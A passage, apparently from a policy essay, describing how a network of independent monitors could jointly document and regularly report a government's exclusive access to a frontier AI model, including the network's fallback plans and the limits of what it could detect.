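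4. **Publish together.** The secretariat presents the findings side by side on a fixed date. It describes the loss of access as confirmed, because two members established it from different evidence. It marks the nonprofit's account of the contract as coming from one source.
5. **Repeat every three months.** The reports continue until others regain access, so that a temporary restriction cannot quietly become permanent.

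The network would not need to decide whether the restriction was justified. Legislators could weigh any real danger of cyberattacks against one government's sole use of the model.

If the government ordered the nonprofit to stop publishing, the other members would announce the order and take over its work on the contract, using the mirrored records. They could not protect the nonprofit's staff from prosecution. They would also lack any classified evidence, and allied governments might press them to drop the subject.

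The network could establish that the government had exclusive access and for how long, but probably not what it was doing with the model. If the developer had never announced the model, no customers would have lost access and the evaluators would not have expected to test it, so all three members could overlook it. A law requiring developers to tell an independent body about models they supply only to governments might help, but a fourth monitor using the same kinds of evidence would not.
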